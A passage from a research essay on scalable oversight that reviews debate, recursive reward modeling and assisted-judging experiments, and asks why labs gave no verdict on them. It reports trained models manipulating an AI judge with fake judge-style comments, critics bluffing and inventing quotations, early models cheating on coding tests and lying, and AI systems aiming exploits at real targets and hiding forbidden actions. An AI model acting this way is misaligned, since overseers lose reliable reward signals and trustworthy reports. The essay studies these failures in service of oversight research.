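where TP counts the solutions that the judge rightly put in the class, FP those it wrongly put there, and FN those it should have put there but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70 percent, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

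| Debater and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | How often the judge checked the work itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 82% → 31% |
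| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This kind of mistake matters most in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked less themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. If it holds for recursive reward modeling, the assistant has to judge the work better than the overseer does, and the overseer has to keep checking the assistant's reports.

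Further rounds of rebuttal barely changed the verdicts, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. OpenAI had already tested something close to a single critique with human reviewers in its self-critique and CriticGPT experiments.

AI judges did less well with the debates that Carro and colleagues had used. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop was not statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 percent. Assistance can therefore make a weak judge less accurate.

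### Whether judging is easier than doing

Recursion works only if judging stays easier than doing at every level, so checking a critique should be easier than writing one, and checking a critique of a critique should be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports supporting results from five tasks. On math questions from the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, annotators answered correctly 66.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 82.5 percent when they critiqued answers and to 90.6 percent when they critiqued the critiques. The higher levels took no more time per question.

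Each level also builds on the work below it, so some of this gain comes from the extra effort spent on each question. When the researchers allowed the lower levels comparable effort and took a majority vote, answering reached 81.8 percent and critiquing 86.6 percent. That cuts the top level's lead over answering from 24 points to 9. The top-level annotators still improved on the earlier judgments, since a simple vote over those judgments reached only 81.3 percent.

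AI models, too, are better at checking solutions than at solving problems. The models that Elasky and colleagues tested as debaters solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems on their own but judged solutions correctly 76 to 91 percent of the time. A judge that approved every solution would be right about as often as the solver was, so the difference reflects some skill at spotting errors.

But the two pairings in which debate failed also had this advantage. These results suggest that assistance may not help even when Leike and colleagues' second assumption from 2018 holds, because the assistant also has to evaluate better than the overseer does.

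#### Judging research proposals

OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher relied on people being able to judge research. In 2022, Leike cited peer review at a machine learning conference as evidence that they can. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well current AI models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The test is to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

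The best model, Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time. The other models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. The margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would make the same choice 77 percent of the time, and they think future models could close the gap.

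Some of the gap may be easy to fix. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question. The researchers and the models had the same scoring guide, which included an instruction not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave the question too much weight. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

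The disagreement among the human researchers may be harder to fix. Before discussion and without filtering for confidence, they agreed on only 53 percent of the comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and they made mistakes independently, each of them would be choosing correctly about 62 percent of the time (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68 percent through discussion and filtering for confidence, then to an estimated 77 percent by also requiring a two-point difference in scores, so the benchmark consists of unusually clear cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

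Under a plan to automate alignment research, judgments like these would supply part of the training signal. If they are only a little better than guessing, the automated researcher may learn to write proposals that only look promising. Recursive reward modeling is supposed to prevent this by giving the raters a capable assistant. But in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics helped only when they were better judges than the overseer. On this task, the best model was a worse judge than the people it would be helping.

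This doesn't rule out useful assistance. TASTE tested whether models could predict researchers' preferences, not whether they could help researchers reach better ones. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, and an assistant with poor taste in research could still point out the mistake. Others concerned how well a technique would work. To resolve those, the raters would need an assistant that understood the subject better than they did.

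The difficulty is smaller where a benchmark can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argued that labs should hand such work to AI but that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. They would also have to judge whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is hard to turn into a score.

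### Whether the gains survive training

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do much worse when a model is being trained to produce answers the judge approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style math problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions to set the rewards, and it stayed the same throughout training. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes it won, while the critic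 earned the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

In the ordinary version, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30 percent of the way through training, it was doing this about 90 percent of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in the ordinary version, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the ordinary version and training directly on the correct answers, which reached 77.3 percent. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

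The critic could manipulate the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, though it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections.

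A critic trained using the correct answers learned to recognize wrong solutions accurately, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. An overseer may therefore gain little from an assistant's knowledge, even when the assistant is rewarded for sharing it truthfully.

### Whether the gains survive repetition

Kenton and colleagues' judge never changed, so their experiment covered one round of oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how oversight would fare over several rounds. It treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, and gave both players Elo ratings, as in chess. A model's rating at an oversight game rises in a straight line with its general ability, except at the low end, where it is flat because models can't play the game at all, and at the high end, where it is flat because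 they have nothing left to learn.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the general abilities of the overseer and the model it oversees. It used four games: the party game Mafia, debate, a game about backdoors hidden in code, and a war game. It then applied the results to a theoretical study of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of a still stronger one. When the strongest model was 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for the backdoor game and 9.4 percent for the war game. The chances were lower still for stronger systems.

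The standard Elo formula helps to explain why repetition is no easy solution. A player rated d points below its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins about 9 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but a failure at any step can spoil all the later ones. The following table uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine, assuming that every step must succeed and that failures are independent.

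| Steps used to cover a 400-point gap | Chance of success if neither side has an advantage | Chance if the game favors the overseer by 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% |

In this example, splitting the gap into steps helps only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight, and even then too many steps make things worse. This is consistent with Leike's hope in 2023 that two or three steps of recursive reward modeling might be enough. But a plan to supervise powerful AI would need much better odds than the 51.7 percent estimated for debate. The estimates also come from short games, so they are a better guide to how the chances change with the gap than to the chance of success in real training.

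### A theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments

Repetition also makes arguments longer, and Barnes and Christiano found that a long argument can contain a false step that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes debate rules that don't require anyone to locate the false step. One debater, the prover, breaks a question into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

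Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can assign each step a 99 percent probability of being true, and the prover can't exploit these estimates without knowing which step is false. The estimates imply that about one step is false, so the judge has good reason to reject an argument that needs all 100 to be true.

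The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. Barnes and Christiano had similarly found that debate can support long arguments if those arguments still hold when a few steps are wrong. The new rules therefore resolve part of their objection, but many practical arguments may still not be stable enough.

The judge is another weak point. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. The critic that won by writing at great length in DeepMind's early trials exploited such an error.

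### From separate parts to the whole loop

In a full test, people would train a model on tasks too hard for them to judge alone, use that model to help them train a stronger one, and repeat this for several rounds. Researchers would hide any answer key until the end, then use it to measure how far the human judgments had drifted from the correct answers.

Bowman and colleagues used human overseers and measured their accuracy, but did not train a new model on the assisted answers. Kenton and colleagues did train a model on assisted judgments, but those judgments came from an AI system that stayed the same. OpenAI's book-summary project used human judges over several rounds, but did not independently measure how much the model's earlier mistakes distorted the judges' choices.

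Sandwiching was designed to test whether assisted oversight works. The overseers would work through every round without expert help, and experts would assess only the final model. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues wrote that they were eager to see trials of debate and recursive reward modeling. A trial with this design could show whether errors grow or shrink from one round to the next.

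## Whether anyone has stated a verdict

Nobody has published a full test of either proposal, so no experimental result has forced anyone to say that one of them failed. The people and companies involved could still have explained what they learned and why they moved on. If they didn't, it is fair to criticize them for abandoning the ideas quietly.

Several easily confused kinds of public statement are relevant to that complaint. A researcher can revise an idea by saying that it needs additions or will achieve less than they had hoped. A lab can change its priorities and move people and computing power elsewhere, even if the old method works. Researchers can report negative results, meaning that a method did no better than a simpler one in tests. Someone can also retract a claim because it was wrong.

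Nobody seems to have retracted anything, though Christiano and Leike have both revised their ideas and Google DeepMind has explained why it prefers debate. Ought's movie-review experiment and OpenAI's book summaries gave some discouraging results for parts of iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling.

### The standard OpenAI set for itself

In August 2022, OpenAI wrote that its main goal was to push current alignment ideas as far as possible and to "document precisely how they can succeed or why they will fail." It planned to run experiments to find where each technique would break. It also wanted to be open about how well its techniques worked in practice, and it committed to sharing its alignment research whenever that was safe.

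To keep this promise for recursive reward modeling, OpenAI would have to say how many rounds of assistance it tried, on what tasks, and whether the assisted judgments were good enough to train on. Three web searches in December 2026 found no such statement from OpenAI about either recursive reward modeling or iterated amplification. Such a limited search could easily have missed a technical post or an appendix.

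In its papers on book summaries, critiques and CriticGPT, OpenAI reported gains but also problems, including errors that built up from layer to layer and critics that invented bugs. When OpenAI changed direction in 2023, Burns and colleagues explained why they wanted a new kind of experiment, and Leike described how to combine weak-to-strong training with recursive reward modeling. Neither announced that OpenAI was setting the older method aside, and Leike still planned to use it at that point.

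OpenAI's general accounts of its approach later stopped mentioning either proposal. This doesn't seem to reflect a general reluctance to admit weakness, since Pachocki wrote openly in September 2026 that OpenAI could rely less and less on its primary bet, chain-of-thought monitoring. In the same essay, he gave RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring as two "great examples" of concrete progress on alignment and monitoring. He didn't include assisted evaluation, one of the three pillars of the 2022 plan, but he was giving examples rather than a full list, so the omission isn't a verdict on the method.

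The 2022 plan also contained two warnings that could have explained a change. OpenAI warned that a major shift in how AI works might make most lessons from models like InstructGPT less useful, and that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, although it thought a good signal would be necessary anyway. Reasoning models and the growing emphasis on monitoring fit these warnings fairly well, but the searches found no statement from OpenAI that either warning had come true.

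### What the two lead authors have said

In the 2018 paper, Leike and his colleagues wanted alignment methods that would keep working for agents with superhuman performance in many domains, and wrote that anything else could serve only as a stopgap. By that definition, Leike accepted a stopgap in December 2022, when he wrote that recursive reward modeling would not scale forever. He may not have seen this as much of a retreat, because he and his colleagues had also said in 2018 that they were aiming for a "minimal viable product" and not for a solution to every safety problem.

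Christiano also revised his view in 2020 and 2021, saying that amplification was unlikely to be a complete solution but was still worth scaling up. He has since joined OpenAI's board. In a November 2026 interview, which he gave as a private citizen and which is summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, and hoped that AI systems would solve the remaining problems.

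Patel's summary doesn't mention amplification. If Christiano counts amplification as a current approach, his estimate covers it along with all of its rivals, so the estimate doesn't show that he thinks amplification has done worse than they have.

### Leike's assessment in January 2026

Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* comes closest to a progress report on the original problem. His group at Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research on "hard fuzzy tasks" for a good part of 2025, but he wrote that it hadn't made much progress and that he didn't really know why. The group's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to add.

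For example, suppose experts rate some short stories, and researchers test whether a model's arguments help a judge predict those ratings. If the experts went by first impressions, the judge may not predict the ratings any better after thinking longer or reading a critique. The disappointing result would then come from the choice of task. Because researchers need labels to measure progress, they may favor tasks that people can already judge quickly.

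Another possibility is that the tasks do benefit from reasoning, but the group's techniques failed to produce the right kind. Giving experts much more time on the same tasks could test this. If their judgments improved, that would show that reasoning helps and make the techniques the more likely problem. Leike didn't say whether the group had tried this.

#### Why he was optimistic anyway

Leike wrote that he had never been more optimistic about alignment. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, though Anthropic fixed most of this before release. By his account, the memo proved too pessimistic. Automated audits found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models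 Anthropic had released in May, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved.

He considered whether the models had only learned to recognize tests. Anthropic had removed training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, so he concluded that test awareness explained only a minor part of the improvement.

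His other reason, as in 2022, was that the goal was modest. Anthropic only needed a model that did alignment research as well as his team and that the team could trust more than it trusted itself. He expected researchers to be able to understand the model's work because it was in their own field. Claude already wrote almost all of the team's research code and could run standard experiments mostly by itself.

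If the model had poor research taste, the team could train it on examples of good taste, or let it try many ideas and keep the interesting results. The team could also have the model repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Leike added that decisions based on taste took up a very small fraction of the team's time.

Most of these reasons are ways of working around hard fuzzy tasks. The improvements came while people could still read and understand what the models wrote, which Leike called doing alignment "on easy mode." In a reply to a reader, he said improving performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the biggest weak points in the plan to automate alignment research. The reader had argued that automated researchers based on one model would share its mistakes, and that nobody could separately check all the small judgment calls made throughout the research process, such as how to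 structure code and which graphs to draw. Leike agreed that shared errors were a worry, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would help catch such errors.

Some later evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. This makes Leike's reassurance about current models weaker than it was in January, though it doesn't show that his audits were wrong about the models he discussed.

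#### Why this is not a verdict on recursive reward modeling

Leike doesn't name recursive reward modeling in his essay. He uses "scalable oversight" for a family of methods that includes debate, and doesn't say which techniques his group tried, whether it used one round of assistance or several, or whether its judges were people or models. He gives no figure for how much of the performance gap those techniques recovered. If his tentative explanation is right, the result mostly reflects the available tasks and would apply to other forms of assistance too.

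The lead researcher on recursive reward modeling had a new team at a different company working on the problem the method was meant to solve, and after months he reported little progress. This is still mild evidence against the approach, because lack of support at OpenAI can't explain it.

### How outsiders recorded the status

People outside the labs had little evidence to judge from. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes on an AI safety course from the time of OpenAI's Superalignment team, presents iterated amplification as an important proposal for scalable oversight and says the team would probably use some of the techniques in the course. This was a reasonable guess, although OpenAI's announcement did not name iterated amplification.

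Course material also seems to have given at least one reader the opposite impression, that people had given up on the method. *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a question on an AI forum, attributes that impression to an introduction to scalable oversight by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. The introduction is probably *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks*, which calls iterated amplification the best-known way of breaking tasks into parts. That doesn't contradict the reader's impression, since a well-known method can be inactive.

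The questioner also believed that Ought's attempts at factored cognition had failed and had made many people pessimistic, but doubted that this settled anything about amplification, because amplification doesn't require subproblems that someone can finish quickly. A copy of the question on a mirror of the forum shows no comments.

Ought had only called its method brittle, and had expected to improve it. By the time the question appeared, at least one reader believed that this unfinished research had failed, and nobody on that page corrected the impression.

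Specialists' surveys were more careful. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind listed both proposals as untested on realistic tasks, and the company explained in its safety plan why it would concentrate on debate. This is the clearest example of a lab saying how it prioritized the two proposals, and it came from the company where recursive reward modeling began.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, commented on the wider family of scalable oversight methods in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He said that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He and Leike could both be right, since simple methods might do well on today's ordinary tasks without helping with the hard, fuzzy ones. Greenblatt also expected a lot to break down once models far surpass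 people.

Researchers are still arguing about the family's prospects. In August 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the debate paper, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, for 90 minutes at a conference. A substantial part of the discussion was about scalable oversight, according to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky thinks current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed. Irving now works on the problem at a new organization, Resolution.

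### Changes of direction that came with reasons

AI safety groups sometimes announce that they are giving up on a line of research or giving it less attention. MIRI was unusually blunt in its December 2020 strategy update, where it said that the research program it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI had kept most of this work private, so outsiders could not check the reasons for the verdict.

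Google DeepMind published much more evidence when its interpretability team changed its mind about sparse autoencoders in March 2025. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the technique would eventually help with ambitious goals, it should already do something that other tools could not easily do.

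The team chose the task of recognizing when a user asks a model for something harmful. The difficult cases were jailbreaks not seen in training and harmless requests containing dangerous-looking text, such as a question about how many words the text had. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity.

| Classifier | Result |
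|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Much worse, and could not fit even the training data |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar kinds of prompts, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity | Clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts |

The last result suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the task needed. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

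Smith and colleagues said they would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. They wrote that their own result would not have justified this by itself, but that several other groups had reported similar disappointments. They said the technique still had uses. For example, it had helped them find misleading patterns in their own training data. They said they might return to it if somebody made significant progress on its main problems. Later that year, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved more generally from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems.

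Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had mainly been trying to understand neural networks completely, and now gave more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gave was that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people could learn less by reading what it wrote. Another was that Anthropic needed to find out why its models had misbehaved in real incidents. These needs are new, so they explain the change of priorities without implying that the earlier research had failed.

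| Line of research | What the organization announced | Reasons it gave | Evidence that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's program from 2017 | It had largely failed | Its leaders had lost hope in it | Little |
| Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | Lower priority for now | Simpler classifiers did better | Detailed results |
| Anthropic's effort to explain models fully | More weight on near-term safety work | Less readable reasoning, real incidents | Model evaluations and incident reports |
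| OpenAI's recursive reward modeling | No announcement found | None found | Papers on separate experiments |

### Whether the silence is a fault

If failures go unreported, newcomers may repeat them. If 20 groups test a useless method, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about one will find an effect by luck. If only that group publishes, everyone else sees a success. Even sparse autoencoders, a popular subject, had "surprisingly few negative results," according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers repeatedly believed promising results until they compared the technique with a strong alternative and the advantage disappeared. They had wanted the technique to succeed, but decided that a rigorous negative result was an important contribution too. Debate research has had a similar problem, since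 comparing debate with a weak version of consultancy can make debate look better than it is.

The lack of a stated verdict can also lead people to drop a sound idea. The forum question shows how this might happen. A student who hears that everyone has given up on amplification, and finds no explanation, may assume that somebody has tested it properly.

The researchers who proposed these approaches promised very little. Leike and colleagues cautioned in 2018 that success was not guaranteed, and that nobody should take their research direction for a plan that would achieve alignment. They described it as a set of questions that would help show whether reward modeling was a scalable solution. OpenAI presented amplification as a very early idea.

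Christiano and colleagues left to future work "a convincing demonstration" on real tasks, with people dividing the tasks into parts. The book-summary project used a realistic task and human judges, but a fixed algorithm still divided the task. If nobody has run the full experiment, the labs have no result from it to retract.

A public verdict can also do some damage. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes DeepMind's report as the apparent turning point for the technique and says the team was stopping work on it. But the team had written that it was not committing to giving up on sparse autoencoders and that future work on them would be valuable. A similar announcement about recursive reward modeling might have discouraged people from testing it before anyone knew whether it worked.

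These are good defenses of the 2018 papers, but they don't fully excuse OpenAI. By 2022 the company was presenting recursive reward modeling as part of its approach to alignment, and it had promised to document what happened to such ideas. Even without a failed experiment, it could have written that it stopped before a full test because another method looked more promising or the test was too expensive. Such an explanation need not take much work, since DeepMind published its report on sparse autoencoders as informal notes that it didn't consider suitable for a paper.

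An explanation would be especially useful now because the missing experiment has become easier to run. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues thought that predicting how a person would split up a realistic task might require a high-quality language model. Such models are now widely available, and anyone considering the experiment would want to know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has already tried it.
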